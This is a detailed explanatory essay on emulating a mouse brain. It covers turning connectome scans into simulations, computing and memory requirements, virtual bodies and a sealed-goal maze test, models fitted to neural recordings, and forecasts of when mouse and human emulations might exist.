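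Forrest Collman, who worked on the cubic millimetre, told Zimmer (2025) in the New York Times that some of the barriers to mapping a whole mouse brain were starting to fall. Progress in automatic tracing supports him. A five-year project that began now would finish in 2031, but it would need funding that nobody has announced and would have to expand, label and image tissue about 500,000 times larger than LICONN's main sample. A finish in the second half of the 2030s is more plausible, if the savings in proofreading hold up in the hippocampus project. The first map will probably be of an ordinary laboratory mouse, so the uploaders would still have to repeat the process on one that had learned the maze.

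## Building the mouse model and running it in a virtual body

A finished map of the trained mouse's brain would list every neuron with its shape, and every synapse with its position and size. A computer can't simulate the brain from this list alone, because the list contains no voltages, currents or times. The modellers can infer some of these from the scan and take others from experiments on different mice, but they will have to guess the rest.

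### From shapes to numbers

The modellers would start with each neuron's type, since most of the borrowed numbers depend on it. A neuron's shape, position and partners usually narrow down its type, and labelled proteins would help if the team had used expansion microscopy. The type then suggests values that no scan shows directly, such as the neuron's membrane resistance and the voltage at which it fires. Physiologists measure these in living brain slices from other mice. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe, modellers can have a computer vary a model neuron's properties until the rate and shape of its spikes match the recordings.

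The sign of a synapse (whether it excites or inhibits) depends mostly on the type of neuron sending the signal. Neurons that release glutamate generally excite their partners, and neurons that release GABA usually inhibit them. But dopamine makes some neurons in the striatum more excitable and others less so, depending on their receptors.

Modellers can calculate a synapse's weight by multiplying its size by a conversion factor. Holler and colleagues' recordings provide this factor for one kind of excitatory connection, but it may differ for every pairing of neuron types. A hundred types make 10,000 pairings, counting direction, and for any pairing nobody has measured, the team would have to use the factor from a similar one.

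A slightly wrong factor can do more harm than random errors in single synapses, because it shifts many weights in the same direction. In the earlier example, a right-turn neuron received 0.19 nanoamps, just short of the 0.2 it needed to fire. In a real brain, that current might be the difference between two much larger ones, say 0.99 nanoamps of excitation and 0.80 of inhibition. If the factor for inhibitory synapses is 5% too low, inhibition falls to 0.76, the net current rises to 0.23, and the neuron, which should be silent, fires about 25 times a second.

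The delay is the axon's length divided by the spike's speed, plus about a millisecond to cross the synapse. A spike moving at 0.3 metres a second takes 10 milliseconds to travel 3 millimetres. The scan shows the axon's length, its thickness and any insulation around it, but the speed also depends on ion channels.

Even if the fixative preserved the neuromodulators perfectly, their levels would be those of a mouse dying under deep anaesthesia, so the team would instead set each region to the levels measured in thirsty, alert mice. It would also start the neurons at plausible voltages and let their activity settle before the first run.

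| What the model needs | Read from the scan | Borrowed from other mice | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron type | Shape, position, partners, any labelled proteins | Descriptions of known types | The type of damaged or ambiguous cells |
| Excitability | Size and branching | Recordings from neurons of the same type | How far this neuron differs from its type |
| Synapse sign | Appearance of the synapse | The transmitter each type releases | The effect where the receptors are unknown |
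| Synaptic weight | Size of the synapse | Strength for a given size | Factors for pairings nobody has measured |
| Short-term adaptation | Perhaps the number of transmitter packets | Recordings from connected pairs | Differences between similar synapses |
| Delay | Length, thickness and insulation of the axon | Speed of spikes in similar axons | The effect of this axon's ion channels |
| Neuromodulator levels | Which neurons release them, and any labelled receptors | Levels in thirsty, alert mice | Concentrations at individual synapses |

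### Why recordings leave some numbers open

Recordings from living mice can correct some of the guesses, but, as with the lobster and worm circuits, many sets of numbers fit the same recordings. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together and both excite neuron C. Weights of 3 and 1 would explain C's recorded response, and so would weights of 1 and 3, because only the sum matters. Recording for longer doesn't help if A and B never fire separately. If C adds up a thousand inputs whose activity varies in only fifty independent ways, the recordings determine fifty combinations of the weights and leave 950 undetermined.

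Activating A alone with light makes it possible to estimate the two weights separately. It also tests whether A makes C fire. If A and C fire together only because a neuron outside the microscope's view drives them both, C won't respond when the light activates A.

Researchers can't test every neuron in a mouse like this, because at one neuron a second, 70 million neurons would take more than two years, about as long as a laboratory mouse lives. They would instead stimulate samples of each neuron type in many mice and use the results to set the conversion factors. The scan also removes much of the ambiguity, because it shows which neurons have no connection and which synapses are larger.

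Modellers can also prevent one error from hiding another by fixing each number at the lowest level where an experiment can measure it. Once slice recordings have set the strength of one kind of synapse, they don't adjust it later to make a whole region, or a whole mouse, behave better. This is slower than tuning everything at once, which may produce a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons.

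### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

One of the largest detailed simulations of mouse tissue ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues presented it at a conference in November 2025. The simulated cortex had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the *Publication* page from the developers of Neulite, the simulation software. SciTechDaily reports that it covered 86 connected regions. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, which took part in the project, told GeekWire that the team modelled each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments. Simulating one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds. He considered this impressive because such detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time.

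The neurons may be less detailed than the number of compartments suggests. Neulite calls them "perisomatic" models. In the Allen Institute's models of this type, the ion channels that produce spikes sit around the cell body, and the dendrites only conduct current. Such a neuron would miss many of the events in single dendritic branches, and capturing those events is a main reason for using compartments.

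For an upload, the wiring is the larger gap. The team used an Allen database of cell types and an Allen atlas of the connections between regions. Both combine data from many mice, and neither lists the individual synapses of any one mouse, so the team had to generate the 26 billion synapses from statistics. The result is a typical mouse cortex that has never learned anything, so even with a body it would not remember that there was water in the labyrinth.

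The model also has no plasticity or neuromodulators, and Arkhipov said its sensory input was not very detailed. Its 9 million neurons roughly match the number in the neocortex, so it probably leaves out the hippocampus as well as the striatum.

Arkhipov cautioned that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate, although SciTechDaily wrote that the digital brain "behaves like a real one". The simulation answered a computing question, whether a machine could handle this many detailed neurons at a useful speed. In May 2026 the Allen Institute still described existing mouse models as models of certain regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons.

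### How much computing a whole mouse needs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s (arithmetic operations a second) and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. Their estimates cover point neurons and neurons with five compartments. For 70 million neurons, the arithmetic comes to between

0.3 × 10⁶ × 70 × 10⁶ ≈ 0.02 petaFLOP/s and 4 × 10⁶ × 70 × 10⁶ ≈ 0.3 petaFLOP/s,

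where a petaFLOP is a thousand trillion operations. The memory comes to 1 to 2 terabytes. A single modern graphics chip can do that much arithmetic.

These totals are only possible if the computer leaves most synapses alone most of the time. With about 230 billion synapses, the rough estimate for a whole mouse brain, each neuron has around 3,300. Updating them all every 0.1 milliseconds would take 33 million updates a second per neuron, already far more than 4 million operations. If each update takes ten operations, an assumed round number for a synapse that tracks its remaining transmitter, the total for the brain is

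230 × 10⁹ × 10,000 × 10 = 2.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 23 petaFLOP/s.

That is roughly 80 to 1,100 times the earlier totals. Most of the extra work is unnecessary, because very little happens at a synapse between spikes. Let x be the fraction of its transmitter that is available. After a spike uses some of it, x recovers along a known curve:

x(t + Δ) = 1 − (1 − x(t)) · e^(−Δ/τ).

Suppose a spike leaves half the transmitter available, τ is 200 milliseconds, and the next spike arrives 100 milliseconds later. The program can calculate in one step that 70% is now available, instead of updating the synapse a thousand times. At an average of four spikes a second, each synapse needs four updates a second instead of 10,000, a 2,500-fold reduction. The reduction is smaller when many neurons fire rapidly. The method also doesn't extend easily to neurons with detailed ion channels, whose voltages change continuously.

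More detailed neurons require much more computation. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated speed of 7.31 petaFLOP/s for the Fugaku simulation. If that speed applies to the run that took 32 seconds per simulated second, each neuron needed about 26 billion operations per simulated second, thousands of times the upper figure from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Level of detail | PetaFLOP/s for a whole mouse brain in real time |
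|---|---|
| 0.3 million FLOP/s per neuron | 0.02 |
| 4 million FLOP/s per neuron | 0.3 |
| Every synapse updated every 0.1 ms | about 23, plus the neurons |
| Every neuron as costly as on Fugaku | about 1,800 |

The estimate in the last row is probably too high, since most mouse neurons are small cells in the cerebellum. Still, the computing needed varies by a factor of up to 90,000 depending on the level of detail, so nobody can say what computer an upload needs until experiments show how much detail it needs. Fitting the model could also take far more computing than running it, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't estimate how much.

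The maze test does not have to run in real time, because the virtual maze can slow down along with the brain. At Fugaku's pace of 32 seconds per simulated second, a hundred one-minute runs would take about 53 hours. Simpler models reached a similar speed long ago. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists an earlier simulation with 58 million neurons, nearly as many as a mouse has, and 8,000 synapses per neuron. It took 65 seconds per simulated second.

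### Why memory and messages limit the speed

Processors running brain models often can't read data from memory fast enough to keep up with their arithmetic. Suppose again that the program updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. Reading one 4-byte number per synapse at each update would mean moving about 9,200 terabytes a second. Each processor in LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used, can read about 4 terabytes a second from its fastest memory. The reading would therefore require about 2,300 processors, while about 380 could do the arithmetic.

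Updating synapses only when spikes arrive removes most of this traffic, but the remaining reads are scattered because each neuron's targets are spread all over the brain. According to Feng and colleagues, this makes memory the main limit on delivering spikes. The Fugaku simulation ran at 7.31 petaFLOP/s, less than 2% of the machine's peak. The gap is likely to grow. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has risen about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips.

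Those links are a problem because spikes produce very small messages. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the average message was 357 bytes, whereas network links typically approach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Their program therefore combines messages that are going the same way. It can do this without delivering any spike late, because spikes take time to travel along axons. If a spike needs 10 milliseconds to reach its target in the mouse, the computer has 100 steps of 0.1 milliseconds in which to deliver it.

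Another method Feng and colleagues use would not work for an upload. They draw their model's synapses at random, so they don't need to store them. Whenever a neuron fires, the program can recreate the same synapses from a stored starting number. In one test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. An upload has to store every synapse, because the mouse's memories depend on details that a random number generator can't recreate.

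The 1 to 2 terabytes cover only the values that change as the model runs, and the wiring must also be stored. Identifying one neuron among 70 million takes 27 bits, or 4 bytes in practice, so recording the target of every synapse takes another 0.9 terabytes. The largest graphics chip that Zanichelli and colleagues mention holds 288 gigabytes, so the simpler models would need about seven to eleven of them. These chips would cost little compared with any estimate for the scan.

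### Giving the upload a body and a maze

The virtual body and maze run in a physics engine, software that calculates how objects move and what they touch. As in Eon's loop, the engine and the brain model run alternately, with the engine sending sensory signals and the brain model returning motor commands. A 2023 study cited in *CORTEX* (2024) had already linked a spiking model of several brain regions to the muscles and skeleton of a simulated mouse, with signals passing in both directions.

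Touch matters most in the labyrinth, because the mice ran in the dark. A mouse sweeps its whiskers back and forth ten or more times a second and detects a wall by how they bend. The engine would have to calculate the force at the base of each whisker. The neurons that carry this information into the brain have their cell bodies just outside it, so a scan of the brain would miss them and the modellers would have to use data from other mice. Eon's fly exchanged signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. A whisker can complete a large part of its sweep in that time, so a mouse would probably need an exchange about every millisecond.

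The upload also needs a sense of balance. The inner ear detects turns of the head, and the brain uses these signals to track which way the animal is facing. If the virtual body turned corners without the right signals, the upload might be in the correct corridor but act as if it faced the other way.

The other senses are simpler to simulate in this maze, but the modellers can't switch them off. The retina keeps sending spikes in darkness, so an optic nerve with no activity would be abnormal. For smell, the team could supply one constant background odour in time with the mouse's breathing.

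The body also has to supply the thirst signals the test requires, or hunger signals if the reward is food. Some neurons in the brain respond to how salty the blood is, so the body model should keep their input at the level found in a mouse that has gone without water.

Signals to the muscles normally pass through the spinal cord. If the team hasn't copied the cord, it needs a controller, a program that turns the brain's commands into limb movements. Good controllers for rodents already exist. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks to make a simulated rat imitate the recorded movements of real rats.

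### When the body gives the wrong answer

A mouse's learned movements are suited to its own body, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out. If the virtual whiskers are too short, the mouse will feel an opening late and may run past it. If the legs are too heavy, it may stumble and lose track of how far it has gone. In either case the upload misses the water even though its memory is intact. A living brain would adapt to the new body, but an emulation with fixed weights can't, so it needs a more accurate body. The team should measure the mouse's limbs, weight and whiskers before preserving its brain. It could also let the motor regions adapt to the virtual body in an empty box, while keeping the weights fixed in regions likely to hold the memory.

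If the upload moves too clumsily to run the maze, the team can test its memory by moving the virtual body for it. Someone who doesn't know the goal moves the body to each of the 64 dead ends in random order, and the team records where activity associated with expecting a reward is highest. A clear peak at the sealed location would suggest that the memory had survived and that the problem was with movement. The lack of a peak would be only weak evidence that the memory was lost, because real place cells can fire differently when an animal doesn't move itself.

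A capable controller causes the opposite error by making a poor brain model look like a living animal, as in the worm-fly hybrid. Merel and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial network to move a virtual rat through a maze and collect rewards, without using a rat's wiring. If a controller like that received the whisker signals directly, it could follow walls and take corners smoothly even if the brain model produced only noise. The controller for an upload should therefore receive only the brain's motor commands and information about the body's posture, and have no map or memory of earlier turns. The team can then replace the brain's commands with noise, and any mouselike behaviour that remains comes from the controller.

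Comparing neural activity is a partial safeguard. Aldarondo and colleagues found that activity in their trained networks predicted activity in the motor cortex and striatum of real rats better than the rats' own movements did. The networks presumably came to resemble those regions because they also had to control a body. A match in motor regions is therefore weak evidence that an upload copied a particular mouse, and recordings from the hippocampus would be a better comparison.

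### Finding the fault

The team can rerun a failed upload from its saved state with one thing changed, but each repair gives it another chance to succeed by luck. If the team resubmits a changed model ten times, and each version effectively picks a dead end at random, the chance that at least one picks the right end is 1 − (63/64)¹⁰, or about 15%. This is another reason to find most of the faults in practice mice. If the team repairs the test upload after someone has opened the seal, it needs another mouse with a new goal for the real test.

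The software could reverse left and right when it assembles the images, and this fault would be easy to miss. The upload may then run without hesitating to the mirror image of the correct dead end. Schlegel and colleagues (2024) found such a reversal in the images behind the FlyWire map of the fly brain, so the team should mark one side of the mouse's brain before cutting it.

| What the upload does | Likely fault | How to check |
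|---|---|---|
| Its neurons fire in unison, as in a seizure | Inhibition too weak, or time steps too long | Halve the time step, then compare the balance of excitation and inhibition with slice recordings |
| Its brain is almost silent | Neurons not excitable enough, or neuromodulator levels too low | Compare firing rates in each region with those of alert mice |
| It falls over or stumbles | Body, controller or spinal cord | Make the same body replay a real mouse's movements |
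| It walks well but runs past openings | Whisker input or delays | Touch one virtual whisker and compare the response with recordings |
| It explores but ignores water in front of it | Thirst signals or dopamine | Change the thirst input in a separate copy |
| It searches like an untrained mouse | Memory lost in the scan, tracing or weights, or stored in something the scan missed | Carry it to all 64 ends, and inspect damaged or filled regions of the hippocampus and striatum |
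| It makes the first turns correctly, then gets lost | Errors in its sense of position, or broken axons of place cells | Start it at later junctions |
| It always goes to the mirror image of the goal | Left and right reversed in the images or the body | Check the mark on the brain, then touch the left whiskers and see which side responds |
| It finds the goal at first but not in later runs | Update rules damaging the memory, or saved state not fully restored | Freeze the weights and restart from the original file |
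| It goes to the same end as uploads of mice with other goals | Controller, virtual maze or a shared preference | Replace the brain's commands with noise, then rotate the maze |

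## Fitting a model to recordings instead of copying the wiring

Tracing 70 million neurons and working out how each one behaves would take so much labour that some people want to skip most of it. They would record a living mouse in as much detail as possible and train an artificial neural network until it did what the mouse did. The network's units would not have to correspond to the mouse's neurons.

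### Lo-fi uploads

In 2023 a group at a workshop on brain emulation turned this idea into a project called Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads. Its members, listed in Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 4*, included Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. The group wanted to record a mouse's whole life on video and audio and infer from the recordings a network that would behave like the mouse. They would also scan the brain, perhaps at high resolution only in selected places. They expected the project to cost about as much as existing machine learning projects, but they did not set out next steps.

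Cannell would record the mouse in an enclosure with cameras and sensors on the walls and on the animal. A virtual copy of the enclosure would hold a virtual mouse with a neural network controlling its body. The software would be differentiable throughout, so it could calculate how a small change to any weight in the network would alter the virtual mouse's movements. Training would adjust the weights to make the virtual mouse move more like the real one. Cannell would then train a second network to predict the first network's weights from a brain scan.

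Cannell's argument rests on distillation, a standard method in which engineers train one network to imitate another. With enough examples of what the original does, the imitator can learn part of how the original works. Cannell thinks AI models trained on captioned pictures have already distilled some of human vision, because people wrote the captions. He wants safe AI inspired by the brain, so he requires only that the copy function as the mouse did. But a mouse's movements may reveal only part of what happens in its brain.

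In *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, Gwern proposes a network divided into modules, one for each brain region, that exchange signals. The network would learn from data that neuroscientists already have from different animals, such as single-neuron recordings from one mouse, a slice of wiring from another, and a measure of whole-brain activity from a third. Each module would learn to reproduce the data from its own region, and together they would learn to reproduce the whole-brain measurements. Researchers could later replace a module with a biologically detailed model. Gwern admits to "furiously handwaving" over how to train the modules together, and the design leaves out two-way connections between regions, which are abundant in real brains.

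Both schemes remain proposals. Researchers have, however, tested the underlying method on parts of the mouse brain and on a whole fish brain.

### Predicting what a mouse's neurons will do

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice as they watched videos. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that the videos included clips from Mad Max because mice see movement better than detail.

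The network has four parts. One uses the mouse's eye position to work out what the animal could see, and another converts its running and pupil size into a measure of its state. The core, the largest part, extracts features from the video. A readout then predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the features at one spot in the scene. Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of data from eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to each new mouse.

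The model's score was the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, adjusted for noise so that a perfect model would score 1. With the shared core, the score for the typical neuron exceeded 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of recording from a new mouse. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. The shared core also helped predict responses to images unlike any in its training. For drifting striped patches, the score exceeded 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of ordinary video, while the other models again needed over an hour.

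This is good evidence that a general mouse model can adapt quickly to an individual. But the model mainly learns which features each of the individual's neurons responds to, and the experiment didn't require the mouse to remember anything. Wang and colleagues say that the model covers only parts of the visual system, in mice that are passively watching.

More data has helped, but slowly. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice to train a network that forecasts the next second of a neuron's activity from the previous second. The best versions reached a correlation of 0.25 with the real activity, or 0.34 if they also received the video. These scores are lower than those of Wang and colleagues partly because they aren't adjusted for noise. Still, a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a neuron's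 activity.

Networks with more than 80 million parameters did hardly any better, so Willeke and colleagues conclude that data is the limiting factor. For one smaller version, going from 8 recording sessions to 323 raised the correlation with video only modestly, from 0.25 to 0.32. The researchers hope that richer recordings might bring sudden new abilities, as scale seems to have done for language models, but nobody has seen this happen in a brain model. Their mice also did nothing more complicated than run and look around.

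### Forecasting a whole fish brain

A larval zebrafish is transparent, so a microscope can record almost all of its neurons at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) turned a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons in one fish into a public forecasting test. A model receives about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and must predict the next half-minute in 32 steps. Its score is the average error across neurons.

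The best model overall with four seconds of input worked directly on the video of the brain, without first reducing each neuron to a single line of numbers. With four minutes of input, most of the models did about equally well. The models generally beat simple guesses, but not always. One such guess was that each neuron would respond as it had, on average, to earlier showings of the same stimulus. At the end of the half-minute, only 53 of 120 runs with the short input beat that guess.

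Two other results matter more for uploading. Among the models given a series of numbers for each neuron, the one that could combine different neurons' activity did not clearly outperform those that treated each neuron separately, even though neurons in a brain influence one another. Errors also tended to be larger in the pallium, which biologists compare to the mammalian hippocampus, where a mouse probably stores part of its memory of a maze. But the pallium may be more active, which would itself raise the error.

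Later work has improved the forecasting tools. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes and repeatedly revises forecasting programs, and reports expert-level results on the zebrafish test. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) describes a model of other zebrafish recordings that predicted the probability of a neuron spiking with an average error below 0.02. That figure covers only predictions one step ahead, and it is hard to judge without knowing how often the neurons spiked. If they spiked in 2% of steps, a model that always predicted silence would have an average error of 0.02.

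### Good forecasts from the wrong mechanism

A model can accurately forecast a brain's activity without working the way the brain does. Researchers can't easily check a model's mechanism against a living animal's, because they don't know how the animal's brain works. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) therefore used a simulated zebrafish, in which every connection between 36 neural units was known.

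Researchers had a language model search for programs that predicted the units' activity while the fish saw three patterns of motion. The best program beat standard forecasting methods on those patterns but failed on a fourth that had been left out of the search. The researchers then calculated how strongly each unit in the program influenced the others, and the result did not match the real circuit.

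The repeat search used a map showing which units were connected, but not how strong each connection was or whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. This time the search found a program that handled the fourth pattern, and the program's connections closely matched the real ones in both sign and strength.

In a further test without information about what the fish was seeing, the circuit's true equations made worse predictions than a guess based on average past activity. Choosing a model by forecasting error alone would therefore have meant rejecting the correct one.

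In the experiment, the program went wrong because it had found statistical shortcuts that worked for the training patterns, and the wiring map ruled them out. But a circuit of 36 units is tiny, and a partial or faulty map of a real brain might help less.

Wang and colleagues' model of mouse vision seems to have a milder form of the problem. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined its internal units as a physiologist would examine neurons. The middle of the network, where signals feed back on themselves, resembled visual cortex fairly well. The early layers did not resemble a retina, and some of their units responded strongly to everything. The last stage achieved its accuracy by combining many specialised features in a way that Bertram and colleagues considered biologically implausible. They call the model a "partial digital twin".

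### What the maze would test

A lo-fi upload, as its proposers describe it, would break the main rule of the maze test, because the film of the mouse's life would include its runs to the water. Let D be everything the builders use for training and G the goal. Whatever network they build, its chance of choosing the right dead end is at most

E[max P(G = g | D)],

where the maximum is over the 64 dead ends g and the average is over possible training data. If D contains nothing about the goal, this is 1/64. One clip of the mouse drinking raises it to 1. A network trained on that clip could run straight to the water even if the mouse had forgotten the maze by the time it died.

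A more sophisticated network that learned as mice do might learn the route from the recorded experiences instead of imitating the runs. It would then be something like a second mouse with the same upbringing. That might be useful, but it would not show that anyone had copied the memory from the first mouse's brain.

A fair test has to withhold everything recorded in the labyrinth, though the builders could record the mouse for months everywhere else. A network fitted only to the mouse's behaviour outside the labyrinth would have a 1 in 64 chance of choosing the right route, because nobody can tell from how a mouse walks around its cage where it once found water. Recordings of its neurons after it left the labyrinth might reveal the route, because place cells in the hippocampus sometimes replay the sequence of a recent route while an animal rests. The builders would still have to work out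 which cells stood for which junctions without any recordings from the labyrinth.

They could also keep the maze runs in the training data and withhold another episode. For instance, the mouse could learn off camera, before the test, that one of several smells comes with a mild shock. If the virtual mouse ran the maze perfectly but treated all the smells alike, its builders would have copied the behavior they saw without capturing the mouse's memory of which smell came with the shock.

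### One per cent of the neurons

Even the largest recordings in mice cover only one to two per cent of the brain's neurons, and most cover far fewer. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to recordings of around 8,000 to 10,000 neurons in each new mouse, roughly one in 7,000 of the neurons in its brain.

If researchers record 1% of neurons at random, they record both ends of only one in 10,000 connections (1% × 1%). Recording neighbouring cells captures a larger share of the connections within that patch but leaves the rest of the brain unrecorded. Fitting the network therefore involves guessing what the unrecorded neurons contribute.

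This matters less for vision than one might expect. Neurons in visual cortex carry much of the same information, which is probably why Willeke and colleagues got good predictions from only 60,000 neurons in eight mice. A single memory may not be repeated across so many neurons. The recordings also miss the hippocampus and striatum, two regions important for memory. Both lie beneath the cortex, and the deepest layer that Wang and colleagues imaged was about 0.4 millimetres below the surface of the brain.

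Even recording every neuron would not solve the whole problem, because training can only fit what affects the data. While a mouse watches a film, the synapses that store its route to the water may have no distinctive effect on its neural activity. A network with that goal and a network with a different one would then fit the recordings equally well. The main advantage of a scan over a recording is that it can detect synapses that are not in use.

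### Combining a general model with one animal's scan

In the mixed approach, researchers would first train a general model on recordings from many animals to capture what mice have in common. They would then scan part of the trained mouse's brain, probably the hippocampus and striatum, and adjust the model to match that mouse. Gwern would use the model to select each region to scan next and continue until the money ran out. As the general model improved, each new individual would need less scanning.

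The savings could be large, since proofreading accounts for most of the cost of a map. The simulated fish suggests that even a map without connection strengths can guide training towards the right mechanism. But Wang and colleagues relied on recordings of the new mouse to adapt their model to it quickly. Nobody has used a scan of a mouse's brain to adapt a general model to that mouse's memories.

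To learn to do so, a network would need many examples of brains that researchers had both recorded and scanned. For mice, the main example is the cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Wang and colleagues used their model's description of what a neuron in it responds to when predicting which of 11 types the neuron belonged to, with 32% accuracy against 9% by chance. Structure and function are therefore related, but in this case far too loosely for one to substitute for the other. The ZAPBench fish will be a better test, because Google and its partners are mapping the wiring of the same animal that was recorded.

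The scanned part would also be hard to join to the general part. A place cell in this mouse's hippocampus sends its axon to particular cells elsewhere in the brain, and the general model has no counterparts to those cells. The builders would have to train a translation between the two parts. If they trained it on the mouse's runs through the labyrinth, the translation itself could learn the route, so they would have to use recordings from other places and hope that it also worked in the labyrinth.

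The builders could not tell from the maze test alone whether they had made an emulation. Suppose the second network that Cannell proposes learned to recognise, from a scan, which dead end a mouse preferred, and passed the answer to a general virtual mouse. The virtual mouse would go to the sealed goal without any leak. The builders would have decoded a real memory, but the virtual mouse's turns would be guided by a label instead of the synapses that guided the real mouse.

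To find out, the builders could, for example, silence a particular group of place cells in other trained mice, note which junctions the mice then get wrong, and silence the corresponding units in the model. An emulation should make similar mistakes, but a model steered by a label might have no corresponding units to silence.

Modellers can fit parameters such as a neuron's excitability to recordings and still have an emulation, provided that the model's parts correspond to the brain's parts and affect one another in the same way.

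| What the builders take from this mouse | What guides the turns | What they have made |
|---|---|---|
| Film and neural recordings | Weights fitted to past behaviour and activity | A simulation |
| A scan, from which software reads the goal | A decoded label | A simulation, even if it passes the maze test |
| Connections and synaptic weights in the hippocampus and striatum | This mouse's synapses there, and a general mouse model elsewhere | At best an emulation of those regions inside a simulation |
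| Connections and synaptic weights of at least 90% of its neurons, with training to fill in missing numbers | Counterparts of this mouse's own neurons | A candidate for a whole-brain emulation |

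## When a mouse or human emulation could exist, and whether AGI comes first

An emulation needs a scan, a method for turning the scan into a model, and a computer that can run it. It becomes possible only when the slowest of the three is ready, so a forecaster can estimate a date for each and take the latest. If the three dates are independent, then

P(possible by year t) = P(scan by t) · P(interpretation by t) · P(hardware by t).

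If each of the three parts has a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three are ready by then is 1 in 8. For an even chance of an emulation by that date, each part would need a 79% chance. A forecast based on computing power alone will therefore usually be too early.

More money brings all three dates forward, though it can't shorten every step. Testing on smaller animals first delays human emulation, because a scan destroys the brain and few people would agree to one before the method had worked on a mouse. A human emulation will therefore probably follow a mouse emulation by at least the time it takes to scan and model a human brain.

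### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, applied this reasoning to a human brain. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs went through these steps:

1. Draw a level of biological detail, centred on electrophysiology (level 5 of the 2008 roadmap) with a spread of about one level, and calculate the computing power it requires.
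2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Draw a future path for the price of computing, fitted to historical data and eventually levelling off, and find the year in which the budget buys enough.
4. Draw the year in which serious work on brain-scale scanning begins, at some point in the following 30 years.
5. Draw how long scanning then takes to succeed (about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten) and how long the neuroscience takes (with a standard deviation of 30).
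6. Take the latest of the three resulting dates.

Of the runs that produced an emulation, only 2.4% did so before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of these runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The median of 2064 leaves out the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough. When those runs are included, half of all runs succeed by roughly 2070. With an older set of computer prices, Sandberg got an earlier median, 2059, but 51% of the runs never produced an emulation. The model also assumes that emulation is possible in principle. Sandberg recommended taking the results with "a great deal of salt", since most of the distributions were his own guesses.

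Hardware has changed most since then. The forum author djbinder (2026) estimates in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* that running one human emulation in real time would take about 20,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Renting them for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $350 million, well within Sandberg's range. If the level of detail djbinder assumes is enough, the hardware already exists, and many of Sandberg's hardware-limited runs would now be limited by neuroscience or scanning.

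There would also be less warning if neuroscience, rather than hardware, were the last requirement to be met. A breakthrough could follow years of apparent standstill, and computers might already be cheap enough to run many copies. If hardware came last, emulations of smaller animals would already have shown that the method works.

Memory is now a tighter limit than processing power, contrary to what Sandberg expected. He ignored memory as a simplification because he thought it would be sufficient many years before processing power was. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, and find that processing power grew about 42,400-fold between them but memory only 540-fold.

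His scanning dates look optimistic too. BRAIN CONNECTS, an American programme that began in 2023, is arguably the start of the industrial scanning he had in mind, but it allows ten years just to build the infrastructure for mapping a mouse brain. He also gave scanning no budget, although a human scan may cost far more than the computer. How much detail an emulation needs and how long the neuroscience will take are about as uncertain as they were in 2014. Updating the model would make the hardware date earlier and probably the scanning date later, so the effect on the median isn't obvious.

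### What later forecasters count as success

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human one in the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says costs could be ten times higher. A mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the latest human date at the end of the century.

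He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. A mouse emulation could therefore exist by the date he predicts and still fail the maze test. His budget for a human emulation looks low, since he calculates by scaling up from a mouse that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives the same three to eight years for flies and zebrafish, and a few decades for humans. The article is about the report that Schons led, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

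Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, has a much more ambitious goal. In spring 2026, Wright reported that the company predicted it would simulate an entire mouse connectome within two years. No such connectome exists yet. Eon could loosely meet the goal by running a mouse-sized network with statistically generated wiring, as researchers have already done for the cortex, but that network would not be a copy of any mouse's brain.

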